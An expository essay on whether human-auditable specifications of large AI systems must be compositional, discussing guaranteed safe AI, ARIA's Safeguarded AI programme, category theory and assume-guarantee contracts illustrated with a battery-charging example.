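# Compositionality and human-auditable specifications of large AI systems

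## What is an auditable specification, and what makes one compositional?

A formal specification states, in a mathematical or logical language, what a system must do or must never do. Engineers routinely write them for automatic controllers, and often for robots and medical devices. For example, a specification might require that a robot arm stay out of a certain region, or that a pump never exceed a certain dose. Because the language is exact, a computer can check a design against the specification, but this doesn't show whether the specification itself is right. Somebody still has to audit it, which means looking for errors such as forbidding too little or relying on a false assumption about the world.

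Specifications of AI systems are harder to audit because they are longer. A specification for a pump may fit on a page, but one for an AI system that runs an electricity grid has to cover weather, demand, equipment and the people who repair the lines. Some researchers in AI safety and applied mathematics hold that people can audit specifications of that size only if the specifications consist of typed parts with explicit rules for combining them. They call this structure compositionality.

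### The three components of guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduces the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that provide a quantitative guarantee about an AI system's behaviour, whereas current practice relies mainly on testing. Three components produce the guarantee. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is a program that establishes how far the system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally with a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

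The world model is there because most of the harm that people fear from AI happens outside the machine. A rule such as "never output a setting above 50" concerns only inputs and outputs, and needs no world model. "Never black out a hospital" does need one, since nothing in a setting itself shows whether a blackout will follow. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, frames the goal in terms of a whole class of world models. If 𝓜 is the class and ε is the level of risk that society accepts, the requirement is

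P_M(harm) ≤ ε for every model M in 𝓜.

Modellers can express some of what they don't know, such as tomorrow's wind, as probabilities inside a single model. Where they have no defensible probabilities, they use a class of models that covers every possibility they cannot exclude, and require the system to be safe in all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, because they doubt that a model of a person could be both accurate and readable. The modeller describes the range of things a person might do, and the verifier has to prove safety for each. This keeps the model short but makes the proof harder.

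Auditors read a description of the AI system's behaviour and surroundings, and do not need to inspect its weights or understand how it works internally. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan of ARIA's research programme, gives the example of a specification that bounds the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have stayed unharmed had the controller done nothing. The controller is a variable in that specification, and may be a large neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues state explicitly that the guarantee holds even if the AI remains uninterpretable.

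Different people audit different components. Domain experts, such as grid engineers or epidemiologists, audit the world models. Dalrymple treats these models as the root of trust for the whole certification and concludes that teams of humans must audit them, so the modelling language has to be readable as well as formal. Dalrymple and colleagues expect specifications to have a wider readership, with regulators and outside observers discussing them and challenging the assumptions behind them, as regulators already do in other safety-critical industries. The verifier requires the least reading. A proof may be far too long for anyone to read, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it, and people need to understand only those lines. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann concludes that as AI agents take over the search for proofs, trust concentrates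 in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit those carefully.

### Legible, auditable, verified against

Three things that one might want from a specification are easy to confuse, though each can occur without the other two. A specification is legible if a person can easily work out what it means. It is auditable if a person with limited time can find the errors in it that matter. Developers have verified a system against it if a machine has checked that the system satisfies it.

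Anyone can read the specification "the assistant must never give harmful advice", but an auditor learns little from it, because the errors that matter will lie in how the AI interprets "harmful", which nobody can inspect. No machine has proved anything about the sentence either. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 to level 7, and they place natural language interpreted by a black-box AI at level 2.

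Suppose an AI system generates a specification of forty thousand inequalities over nine thousand unnamed variables, and a proof checker confirms that a controller satisfies them all. The check may be sound, but nobody knows what it has proved about the controller's behavior.

People can also audit a specification they cannot read. Suppose a lift's specification is written in temporal logic, a specialist notation for stating what must hold at which times, and the lift engineer cannot read it. A tool can show the engineer short simulated runs that the specification permits. If the lift moves off with its doors open in one of them, the engineer has found a serious error in the specification. Ammann similarly describes auditing as building justified confidence with tools that reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

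Mixed cases are probably more dangerous. At level 4 of the ladder, a specification has logic at the top and learned neural components underneath, which connect words like "injured" to states of the world. A person can read the top line, and a verifier can prove a bound on it. But the network behind "injured" may not count a concussion as an injury, and an auditor has no good way to find that out by reading. Readable text is therefore weak evidence that a specification is auditable.

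Compositionality enters at Level 5, which Dalrymple and colleagues describe as the use of compositional specifications, with AI systems writing the parts and people auditing every one. The definition does not mention an audit of the whole. Omitting that audit is reasonable only if someone who correctly understands all the parts can use that knowledge to understand the whole correctly.

### From sentences to systems

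The idea of compositionality comes from the study of language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the traditional view is that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine what it means. Someone who knows the words in "book thieves steal", and the rules that join noun to noun and noun phrase to verb, can understand the sentence without having seen it before. Road signs seem to work similarly. A driver who has learned the red circle with a diagonal bar and the arrow that bends left can read a no-left-turn sign, and can presumably also read a sign with a truck in place of the arrow.

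Compositionality has a local and a global version. Under the local version, the meaning of an expression depends only on the meanings of its immediate parts and the rule that joins them. If "biblioklepts" means exactly what "book thieves" means, then replacing one with the other cannot change the meaning of "book thieves steal". The global version is weaker because the inner structure of a part can affect the meaning of the whole even when the part's own meaning stays the same. An auditor would want the local version, because it lets them ignore a part's inner structure once they know what the part means.

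For systems, the same idea becomes an equation. *Composition, Cooperation, and Coordination of Computational Systems* (2016) separates the act of joining systems from the question of which properties survive it. A property α is compositional if its value for the whole follows from its values for the parts alone:

α(comp(S₁, …, Sₙ)) = f(α(S₁), …, α(Sₙ)).

Here comp is the operation that joins the systems S₁ to Sₙ, and f is a fixed rule of calculation. For mass, f is addition. A property with no such rule counts as emergent.

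Much depends on what one chooses to record about the parts. If someone pours two buckets of water together, the two temperatures do not settle the temperature of the mixture, since one bucket may be bigger. Record the volumes as well and, near enough, they do:

T = (V₁T₁ + V₂T₂) / (V₁ + V₂).

Temperature alone is not compositional, but temperature and volume together are. Describing the parts more fully can often restore compositionality like this, and there is no natural limit to how much description one can add. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a formal result that any semantics can be encoded as a compositional one if the meanings may be abstract enough. If the description of each part has to cover everything the part might do in any combination, the equation still holds, but the parts are as hard to read as the whole. An auditor therefore needs compositionality with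 short descriptions, and whether a given AI system and its surroundings allow them is an empirical question.

A specification can be divided into modules without being compositional. In a specification of twenty files, for example, file 3 might require a valve to stay shut unless the pressure exceeds a limit that file 11 sets and file 17 changes during maintenance. Anyone who reads only file 3 will be wrong about when the valve may open. Squishy Computer's *Compositional components, emergent protocols* calls a modular system compositional when its modules combine without side effects. The essay quotes the computer scientist Jules Hedges, who applies compositionality to how people think about a system as well, so that "reasoning about the system should be done recursively on its structure". In a passage that downes.ca quotes, Hedges also calls compositionality "strictly necessary for working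 at scale". In a compositional version of the valve example, file 3 would declare the limit as an input, and a wiring diagram, a formal picture of which outputs feed which inputs, would show where the limit comes from during normal operation and during maintenance.

Such diagrams can do mathematical work. In *The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic* (2015), every open system has an interface, which lists its input and output ports. Write OS(X) for the set of all systems with interface X. A diagram that places boxes with interfaces X₁ and X₂ inside a larger box with interface Y then defines a function

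OS(X₁) × OS(X₂) → OS(Y).

The diagram defines how any two systems that fit its inner boxes form a combined system, much as a rule of grammar defines how words combine. Whether a particular safety property of the combined system follows from properties of the two parts is a separate question.

In its call, ARIA asks for three ways of combining world models, and an electricity grid could need all of them. A model may switch between modes, such as normal running and storm conditions. Two models may have to match at a shared boundary, as models of two regional grids must give the same value for the power that flows between them. Or the behaviour of one system may set the parameters of another, as when a weather model feeds a model of demand.

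### Types

A type is a label that limits what may connect to what. Suppose a power meter and a thermometer both output the number 21. If a program handles these readings as plain numbers, someone can connect the meter to a heating controller, which will treat 21 kilowatts as 21 degrees. If the meter's output has the type "power in kilowatts" and the controller's input has the type "temperature in degrees Celsius", the computer can reject the connection before anything runs. A typed interface is a declared list of the types of all a part's inputs and outputs.

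An interface can be more detailed than a list of units. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) define a machine's interface as the observations one can make of it and the actions one can take on it. The available actions may depend on the current observation. For example, a door that shows "open" need not accept the command "unlock".

Types rule out one class of mistakes, so the auditor doesn't have to check for it, but they miss others, such as a thermometer of the right type installed in the wrong room. Contracts can rule out more because they also state what a part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs when those assumptions hold.

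### Categorical cybernetics

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies composition. A category has objects and arrows between them. An arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C combine into an arrow from A to C, and in a longer chain the result is the same whichever neighbouring arrows are combined first. If the objects are types and the arrows are processes, the requirement that one arrow end where the next begins is the rule that prevents the power reading from being connected to the temperature input.

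Categorical cybernetics uses this mathematics to describe systems that control, learn and play games. CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?* (2022) traces the term to a 2019 blog post and defines cybernetics as the control theory of complex systems. The field centres on processes in which information flows backwards as well as forwards. For example, a neural network computes its answer forwards, and during training information about its error passes back through the layers to show how each should change. Researchers in the field found that Bayesian inference and strategic play fit the same pattern. *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) proposed a common framework for processes that interact in both directions with an environment and with a controller. In a learning system the controller is an optimiser such as gradient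 descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step, and in a game it is a combination of players. Topos Institute's *Categorical systems theory* (2021) introduces a neighbouring field that applies category theory to the design and analysis of systems of any kind.

ARIA's programme draws on both. Its call lists open games, the field's models of strategic play, among the things the programme's modelling language might express, and categorical systems theory among the approaches ARIA would welcome. Ammann justifies the choice by arguing that circuits, graphs and many existing modelling notations are all diagrams in the categorical sense, collections of objects related under specific rules, so one foundation could cover them all. Ammann calls this a bet, and ARIA has kept to it through a change of director and a turn towards cybersecurity as the first field of application.

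## Why would a large specification have to be compositional?

ARIA can bet on compositional foundations without believing that every alternative will fail. The necessity claim is stronger: beyond some size, people can audit a specification only if it is compositional. Several authors supply pieces of an argument for it. At full strength, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person can consider only a limited amount of material at once, and this limit does not rise when the system gets bigger.
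2. The number of interactions that might matter can grow much faster than the number of parts.
3. So beyond some size, no auditor can consider every interaction among fully described parts.
4. The only way to cope is to forget how each part was built and rely on a short description of it, its interface.
5. Relying on interfaces is safe only if they settle everything that matters about the whole, which is what compositionality means.
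6. So beyond some size, people can audit only compositional specifications.

The argument combines a psychological premise, that attention is limited, with a mathematical one, that the number of possible interactions grows. The claim that auditors can cope only by relying on interfaces is partly psychological and partly a guess about what tools people will have. The argument leaves open the empirical question of whether short descriptions of the parts are enough for large real systems. If they aren't, the conclusion could still be true, but nobody could audit any large specification.

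### Counting interactions

A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts and 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more. If an auditor spends five minutes on each pair, the 4,950 pairs in a system of 100 parts take about ten working weeks. The 499,500 pairs in a system of 1,000 parts take about twenty working years, which a large team could still manage. But if problems can also come from larger groups, 20 parts form more than a million groups to check, and 100 parts form about 10³⁰, which is too many for any team.

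These counts include every possible interaction, and most of them may not matter. If each of 1,000 parts connects to only six others, there are 3,000 connections, and checking them at five minutes each takes 250 hours. A wiring diagram shows the auditor which connections to check. The auditor can safely skip the other interactions only if the parts cannot affect each other except through these connections.

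It seems hard to deny Squishy Computer's point that brains are small and many problems are big, so people break problems down into person-sized units. Bartosz Milewski, in a category theory lecture transcribed in Dyalog's *Composition*, suggests that composability may be a property of human brains and not of nature. On this view, people look for structure everywhere and give up where they find none. If he is right, an auditor's need for separable parts is no reason to expect an epidemic or an electricity market to have them.

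The premise has to be a limit on how much an auditor can consider at one time, not on total working hours. Suppose every composite part contains ten smaller ones, and every interface fits on one page. A system of 1,000 basic parts then has 111 composite parts in three layers. To audit a composite part in any layer, someone reads its interface, the ten interfaces inside it and a wiring diagram. But there are 1,111 parts to audit in total, and a system of 10,000 basic parts would have 11,111. As systems grow, an auditor with a fixed number of hours would eventually run out of time, even with a perfectly compositional specification. Composition keeps each task small and lets many people share the work, but the total still grows with the system. Repeated parts reduce the total somewhat, since one audit of a standard pump can serve for every copy.

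### Forgetting how a part was built

The idea that people cope with size by forgetting comes from Hedges's doctoral thesis, *Towards compositional game theory* (2016). The phrase "strictly necessary" comes from a short essay on compositionality in the thesis's introduction, which Hedges later published as a blog post.

Hedges suspects that interfaces and compositionality are the same thing. The key is being able to work with an object "after intentionally forgetting how it was built". An engineer who connects a pump in an oil refinery relies on a high-level description of how the pump behaves, although a huge amount of engineering may have gone into the pump. A programmer uses a computer without knowing how their employer pays the electricity bill. Hedges adds that the complexity of an interface "stays roughly constant as systems get larger". A programmer can therefore use a piece of software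 without knowing whether it contains one line of code or millions.

Forgetting a part's internal details also makes the part easier to replace. *Compositionality and String Diagrams for Game Theory* (Hedges, Shprits and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a function specified as "sort a list", which a programmer can switch from one sorting method to another without changing any other code. Presumably, if a part changes internally but still satisfies the same interface, an auditor has to re-audit only that part.

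Much of the evidence that large specifications have to be compositional comes from the success of software. Hedges and colleagues ask how a junior engineer can progress within a few years from textbook examples to working with a team of 100 people on tens of millions of lines of code, and they call compositionality the most fundamental answer. *Compositional game theory* (2016) gives the same explanation. It is plausible, but none of these works compares compositional and non-compositional programs of the same size. Software teams also rely on testing and code review, so their success doesn't show how much compositionality contributed.

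Hedges's argument also does not establish that compositionality is "strictly necessary". Hedges points out that without it, a technique that solves one problem may be useless for a problem ten times larger, and gives the example of differential equations, where a small change to an equation usually makes the technique that solved it stop working. This shows that scaling up can fail without compositionality, but not that it must. Hedges also treats compositionality as a matter of degree, which software acquired gradually as programmers invented code blocks, functions, classes and modules. If so, Hedges should say how much compositionality an auditor needs, but gives no threshold.

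### When is an interface short enough?

The example of the 1,111 parts depends on interfaces staying one page long. Suppose instead that each composite part's interface is half as long as the ten interfaces inside it combined. Interfaces then become five times longer with each layer, and after three layers the top one is 125 pages long. The specification is still compositional, but auditors near the top have nearly the same problem as before.

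Hedges' own work on game theory shows how an interface can become large. Players' behaviour depends on what the other players do, so a description of one player in isolation is not enough to predict the game. Hedges' solution is to describe how each part would behave in every possible environment. In the simplest kind of open game, the central piece of this description is a function

E: X × (Y → R) → 𝒫(Σ).

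Here X is the set of things the player might observe, Y the available choices, R the possible payoffs and Σ the player's strategies. Given an observation and a rule that turns choices into payoffs, E returns the set of equilibrium strategies. The rule represents the rest of the world, including the other players.

With ten choices and ten possible payoffs there are 10¹⁰ such rules, so a complete table of E would be far too long to read. An ordinary player's interface can still be short, because "pick a choice with the highest payoff" covers every row. A large neural network may not follow any rule that can be stated so briefly, in which case the modeller has to choose between a very long interface and a short one that leaves things out.

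A short interface can also be hard to understand. Hedges developed open games using a program that could test candidate definitions quickly, and writes, "I still genuinely struggle to understand the resulting definitions". Someone who uses the diagrams can avoid most of that mathematics, as Hedges and colleagues point out, and computers can do the error-prone calculations. But an auditor who relies on the diagrams has to trust the underlying definitions, which a grid engineer is unlikely to understand better than Hedges does.

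In practice, interfaces often leave out details that matter to their users. Programmers call such abstractions leaky. For example, a program may use the same command to open a file on a local disk or a remote one, but the difference shows when the network fails. Lambda the Ultimate's *On compositionality* (2018), a note on Hedges' blog post, raises leaky abstractions as a reason to doubt any sharp line between compositional and emergent systems. It also argues that compositionality depends on how people use a language as well as on the language itself. Hedges lists jump statements, which send a program to another point in its code, among the features that damage compositionality. But according to the note, Linux kernel programmers use jumps with little trouble because they follow a strict coding style. An auditor would therefore have to know whether a specification's writers kept to such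 rules.

The word "interface" is also a problem, because Hedges lets it cover a type, a contract or any other high-level description. If every useful summary counts as an interface, and interfaces are the same thing as compositionality, then the necessity claim is true by definition and rules out almost nothing. The claim has content only if compositionality has the stricter meaning from the previous section, that what matters about the whole follows from descriptions of its parts.

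On the stricter meaning, people can sometimes summarise a system without composing anything. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss self-driving cars, where nobody may be able to formally define correct behaviour for the object detector, including exactly what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image. Engineers can still define safety for the whole car, for instance as not colliding with anything, so the whole is easier to specify than one of its parts. A defender of the necessity claim can reply that the car still needs a model of the road and the other people on it, and that this model will be large. That seems right, and suggests the claim is more plausible for world models than for safety specifications.

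### Models that cross disciplines

*Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling* (davidad and Lynch, 2023) makes a different case for compositionality, based on scientific modelling. (davidad is David Dalrymple, who later directed ARIA's programme.) The paper's starting point is that real problems often cross disciplines, and that people in one field may not understand another's assumptions. A hydraulic machine, for example, involves both rigid bodies and fluids. A pandemic model may have to combine the virulence of different strains, people's movements and unrecorded cases. Some of these quantities change continuously and others jump, and modellers can put probabilities on only some of the unknowns. Dalrymple and Lynch want a framework in which people can state all such models exactly, combine them and translate between them.

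Davidad and Lynch complain that the best available models often have no definition except their own code, and that it is hard to trust "more than 100,000 lines of mathematically ill-specified Python code". They object mainly that the code has no exact mathematical meaning, though the complaint resembles the argument from limited attention. A model could have an exact meaning and still be one undivided block. They want an exact definition mostly so that they can compare faster approximations against it.

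They also put differential equations first on their list of systems for the framework to cover, while Hedges calls the theory of differential equations the ultimate non-compositional theory. Both can be right, because joining two equations is different from joining their solutions. Newton's equations for three bodies take only slightly more space than those for two, but the orbits of two bodies have an exact formula and those of three, in general, have no comparable one. davidad and Lynch say that their approach does not depend on finding better solutions to such systems. An auditor may therefore be able to read a compositional world model line by line and still be unable to work out its consequences by reading, though a verifier might be able to bound them.

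In the strongest claim of their essay, davidad and Lynch write that category theory is "the only conceptual technology and intellectual tradition" mature and broad enough to have a chance. Someone could accept that auditors need compositional specifications but reject this claim, because engineers can write typed interfaces and contracts without category theory. davidad and Lynch do not compare category theory with alternatives in any detail. They acknowledge that they don't yet know which categorical structure they need, and they state as conjectures the results that would show they are on the right path.

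ARIA's original plan similarly uses the need for human audits to justify a readable modelling language, but not a compositional one. Its reason for compositionality is that models from separate fields have to work together, as when a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. The plan also cites Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which warns against building simple human ideas about the world into AI systems because the world's complexity is endless. ARIA concludes that nobody can fix the vocabulary in advance, and that people need a general framework to which they can keep adding models.

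Dalrymple (2024), in *Programme Discussion Report*, describes a "conviction" that categorical accounts of how systems combine could lead to much more useful modelling languages, and compares this to the relational model of 1970, which gave databases a foundation in set theory. One reason given at the meeting for wanting compositional specifications was their use in machine learning, where a specification may serve as a prompt for an AI system, as the basis of a verifier that steers its training, or as a draft for it to refine. In its 2026 plan, ARIA repeats the database comparison and expects AI agents to be the heaviest users of the new foundation. ARIA also hopes that a small human team will be able to audit the work of a much larger fleet of agents, but it relies mainly on new tools for human-AI interaction to make that possible. So although the argument from limited attention fits ARIA's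 programme well, ARIA mostly justifies composition in other ways.

### The levels of specifications and world models

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to specifications and to world models on separate scales. Both scales rank approaches by how much safety they would provide if they succeeded, not by how likely they are to succeed.

| Level | Safety specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
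| 0 | None | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A pool of people judges safety by intuition | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Hand-written, for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Causal models that human domain experts have fully audited |
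| 4 | Logic at the top, with learned neural components for some concepts | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law |
| 5 | Compositional, with parts that AI writes and people audit | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| 6 | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalise | |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want in every context | |

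Dalrymple and colleagues place compositional specifications at Level 5 of their scale, and specifications at the two levels above do not have to be compositional. They say that Level 6 takes substantial effort, but not that it is impossible without composition. They argue that society needs guaranteed safe AI, but they do not claim that a large specification must be compositional for humans to audit it. One could try to derive that claim from their scale by adding the premise that people would only ever manage to write a comprehensive specification in modules, which may well be true.

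Level 3 world models depend most directly on auditors. The definition requires a full audit by domain experts but does not specify how the models should be built. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write them as probabilistic programs, which might be readable by default if the language models learned from human-written code. They also expect builders to mix levels within one system, for example by combining a very rigorous model of the sensors with a weaker one of the people nearby.

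Outside Level 5, they recommend composition mainly to reduce computation. Deriving a world model from physics would take an immense amount of computation, so they propose building it from approximate modules, much as scientists treat fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. They also want verifiers to split one large proof into smaller proofs about components. For AI components that have no formal specification, they point to techniques that automatically infer a division into parts and contracts between the parts. A verifier can use an inferred contract whether or not a person could understand it, so we can't conclude that human auditors need composition just because machines do.

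### Provably compliant systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) also argue, in *Provably safe systems*, that building AI systems that provably satisfy human requirements is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They want people to have extremely high confidence that the world is safe, not just for it to turn out to be safe. Their claim is about proof and depends little on human attention, because cheap and reliable hardware can check a proof even if the AI that found it is inscrutable.

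Dalrymple and colleagues describe their provably compliant systems as a compositional hierarchy that extends down to the physical level. It goes that deep because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The lowest level consists of fairly simple devices such as sensors, memory and microprocessors. Each comes with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification, which includes a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Builders combine these devices into larger systems, and verify each larger system by verifying its components, then the components of those, and so on down.

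This is close to Hedges' picture of reasoning about a system recursively on its structure, except that a machine does most of the reasoning. People still have to decide whether each specification requires the right thing. That may be easy for some near-term products. Dalrymple and colleagues count DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only in certain places, among tasks that need no complex specification. An auditor might be able to read the whole specification for such a chip in one sitting. Hedges and colleagues also admit that their compositional approach to games looks like unnecessary complexity at small scales. Even if it is true that large specifications have to be compositional, this applies only above some size, and none of these authors estimates that size.

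### Necessary, affordable or merely helpful

People who say that large specifications "must" be compositional could mean at least three things. The strong claim is that no tool, team or other kind of description would let people audit a large specification without compositional structure. Defending this claim would require ruling out methods that nobody has invented yet, and it would be refuted by one convincing case in which people reliably found the errors that mattered in a large specification without that structure. Hedges' "strictly necessary" comes closest to the strong claim in this literature, though Hedges was writing about work at scale in general and not about audits.

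The practical claim is that non-compositional methods might work, but would take more expert time than anyone will pay for. Squishy Computer makes a similar claim about software, calling compositional components the only way we know "(yet)" to build reliable software at scale. The practical claim could become false if AI tools get good at finding counterexamples, because auditing an undivided specification of a given length would then take less expert time. But the same progress may also produce much longer specifications, so it's not obvious whether the total time needed will rise or fall.

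The modest claim is that compositional structure, meaning typed parts with clear interfaces, helps auditors find more of the important errors in a specification, or find them sooner. Researchers can test this by planting errors in two versions of the same specification and giving each version to a different group of readers. A clear benefit would be reason enough for ARIA to build compositional languages, even if auditors could manage without them.

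## How do checked parts add up to a checked whole?

The necessity claim depends on interfaces that determine the important properties of the whole system. For some safety properties, engineers have known how to write such interfaces since the 1980s, using assume-guarantee reasoning. Capucci and Myers, with funding from ARIA, restated this method in category theory. Their version shows what has to be checked in each part and in the connections between parts, and why those checks together cover the whole system.

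*Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) points out that every system misbehaves if its surroundings are hostile enough, so to prove anything useful about a system, one has to specify its surroundings too. The assumptions in each part's contract specify that part's surroundings.

Consider a charging station with two parts. A limiter receives a request for a kilowatts and sets the charging power c to min(a, 4), so it never passes on more than 4 kW. The battery heats up as it charges. At each tick of a clock, its temperature changes from t to

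t' = t/2 + 5c,

and it is safe up to 40 degrees. The task is to show that the battery stays safe whatever power the driver requests, without analysing the limiter and the battery together.

### Machines and contracts

A Moore machine is a simple mathematical model of a part that reacts to inputs. It has a set S of states, and its interface consists of a set A of actions and a set O of observations. Two functions describe how it works:

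update u: S × A → S
view v: S → O

The update takes the current state and an action and gives the next state. The view gives what an outsider can see in a given state.

A contract consists of an assumption α about actions and a guarantee γ about observations. To prove that a machine fulfils its contract, someone has to find a statement φ that describes the machine's safe states, and then prove two implications:

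φ(s) and α(a) ⇒ φ(u(s, a))
φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s))

In words, a machine in a safe state moves to another safe state if the action satisfies the assumption, and whatever it shows in a safe state satisfies the guarantee. So if the machine starts in a safe state and the assumption holds at every tick, the guarantee holds at every tick as well. Here are both parts of the charging station in this form:

| | Limiter | Battery |
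|---|---|---|
| State | charging power c | temperature t |
| Action | requested power a | charging power c |
| Update | min(a, 4) | t/2 + 5c |
| View | c | t |
| Assumption α | none | c ≤ 4 |
| Safe states φ | c ≤ 4 | t ≤ 40 |
| Guarantee γ | c ≤ 4 | t ≤ 40 |

The limiter meets its contract because min(a, 4) is at most 4 for every a. The battery meets its contract because, if t is at most 40 and c is at most 4, then t/2 and 5c are each at most 20, so t' is at most 40.

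In a more realistic limiter, φ might be a long statement about a hundred internal variables. The battery's auditor would still need to read only "c is at most 4". Contracts therefore formalize Hedges' idea of intentionally forgetting how a part was built.

### Wiring diagrams as lenses

A wiring diagram specifies where each part's inputs come from and what the combined system outputs. As Schultz, Spivak and Vasilakopoulou (2019) define it in *Dynamical Systems and Sheaves*, every input of an inner part receives its signal from either an output of an inner part or an input of the whole system, and every output of the whole system comes from an output of an inner part.

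These rules amount to two functions. If A₁ and O₁ are the actions and observations of all the inner parts together, and A₂ and O₂ are those of the whole, the functions are

out: O₁ → O₂
in: O₁ × A₂ → A₁

Such a pair is called a lens. Observations travel outwards through it and actions travel inwards. In the charging station, the inner parts show the pair (c, t) and the driver's action is a. The wiring is

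out(c, t) = t
in((c, t), a) = (a, c).

The driver sees only the temperature, the limiter gets the driver's request, and the battery gets the limiter's output.

A Moore machine is also a lens, with its view as the outward function and its update as the inward one. This means that connecting machines is the same operation as composing lenses. If s lists the states of all the parts and u updates them all at once, the combined machine has

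view(s) = out(v(s))
update(s, a) = u(s, in(v(s), a)).

For the charging station, the update takes (c, t) to (min(a, 4), t/2 + 5c). Suppose the battery starts at 20 degrees with no power flowing, and the driver keeps requesting 10 kW. The temperature is 10, 25, 32.5 and 36.25 degrees at the next four ticks, and it keeps rising towards 40 without exceeding it.

A combined machine can do things that none of its parts can. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025), which supplies much of the mathematics behind the contracts paper, gives the example of two connected counters that each count only 0, 1, 0, 1. The output of one counter feeds the other, which therefore keeps track of the twos digit of a binary number, and the pair counts from 0 to 3. Neither counter's description includes counting to 3, but this behavior follows from the two descriptions and the wiring.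 *Algebras of Open Dynamical Systems on the Operad of Wiring Diagrams* (Vagner, Spivak and Lerman, 2014) uses an old example of the same kind, a set of tanks connected by pipes, to relate descriptions of a system at different levels of detail.

### The rule for combining certified parts

The wiring needs a check of its own. Let α and γ be the assumption and guarantee of the whole, and αᵢ and γᵢ those of part i. Capucci and Myers call a wiring diagram certified if two implications hold for all observations o of the parts and all actions a on the whole:

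all γᵢ hold of o, and α(a) ⇒ all αᵢ hold of in(o, a)
all γᵢ hold of o ⇒ γ(out(o))

The parts' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, must imply every part's assumption. The parts' guarantees must also imply the guarantee of the whole.

Write M ⊨ (α, γ) if machine M fulfils that contract, and W(M₁, …, Mₙ) for the machine that results from connecting M₁ to Mₙ by the wiring diagram W. The rule for combining certified parts, which Capucci and Myers label COMP, is then:

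if Mᵢ ⊨ (αᵢ, γᵢ) for every part i,
and W is certified for these contracts and (α, γ),
then W(M₁, …, Mₙ) ⊨ (α, γ).

The proof covers a single clock tick. If every part is in a safe state, each part's contract ensures that its guarantee holds. Because the wiring is certified, every part's assumption then holds too, so each part's contract ensures that it moves to a safe state. The same argument applies at the next tick, and no step requires examining the insides of two parts at once.

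In the charging station, the limiter assumes nothing. The battery assumes that c is at most 4, which the limiter guarantees. The whole station's guarantee, that t is at most 40, is the same as the battery's. The wiring check therefore passes, and the station is safe whatever the driver requests, as long as it starts with c at most 4 and t at most 40.

The rule also covers feedback loops, where each part's guarantee depends on the other's. For example, a limiter may keep the power low as long as the battery is cool, while the battery stays cool as long as the power is low. The argument avoids circularity by using induction over time. A Moore machine's view depends only on its current state, so if both states are safe now, both guarantees hold now. The contracts then ensure that both states are safe at the next tick. The only other requirement is that both parts start in safe states.

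### What types catch and what only contracts catch

Suppose somebody replaces the limiter with a more powerful one that sets c to min(a, 5). Both limiters output a power in kilowatts, which is what the battery takes as input, so the types still match. But the wiring check fails, because it now requires every c up to 5 to be at most 4.

The failure points to a real danger, because a battery at 40 degrees that receives 5 kW reaches 20 + 25 = 45 degrees at the next tick. If the battery starts at 20 degrees and the driver again keeps requesting 10 kW, its temperature over the next four ticks is 10, 30, 40 and 45 degrees, and it keeps rising towards 50. Type checking would have caught a limiter that reports its output in amperes, but not one that delivers too many kilowatts.

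Software has the same problem. HAMR, a tool for building and verifying embedded systems, comes with a worked example in which one component adds 1 to the number it receives. The ports can carry any 32-bit integer, including the largest, and adding 1 to that value causes an overflow. The component's contract therefore assumes an input between −1,000 and 1,000, and the engineer has to prove that every input stays within this range.

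The right types would also have caught the limiter. If the battery's input had the type "power of at most 4 kW", a type checker could reject the new limiter. This is close to how Capucci and Myers construct their theory. They treat a certified machine as a Moore machine whose sets of states, actions and observations each come with a condition attached, which makes a contract a richer kind of type. Richer types can be harder to check, because a computer can compare two labels instantly, but proving that one condition implies another can be arbitrarily hard.

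A safe system can fail the wiring check. Suppose a limiter alternates between 5 kW and 2 kW. From a start at 20 degrees, the battery warms to 35, cools to 27.5, warms to 38.75, and then keeps swinging between just under 40 and just under 30. The system is safe, but the lowest upper limit this limiter can guarantee for c is 5, so the check fails. For the design to pass, the contract would have to describe the alternation.

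*Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) discusses a style of assume-guarantee reasoning in which assumptions can themselves be small machines, and so could describe a pattern like this. The style is complete, meaning that whenever a system meets a specification, some assumption allows a proof by parts. But completeness doesn't limit how long that assumption is, so the problem of long interfaces remains.

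### Carrying a certificate back from a simpler model

People often want to audit a simplified model and then rely on the result for a more detailed one. Capucci and Myers have a second rule for this, labelled SUBST. It requires a function σ that translates each state of the detailed machine M into a state of the simplified machine M'. If the two machines take the same actions, and f translates the detailed observations into simplified ones, then σ has to satisfy

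σ(u(s, a)) = u'(σ(s), a)
f(v(s)) = v'(σ(s)).

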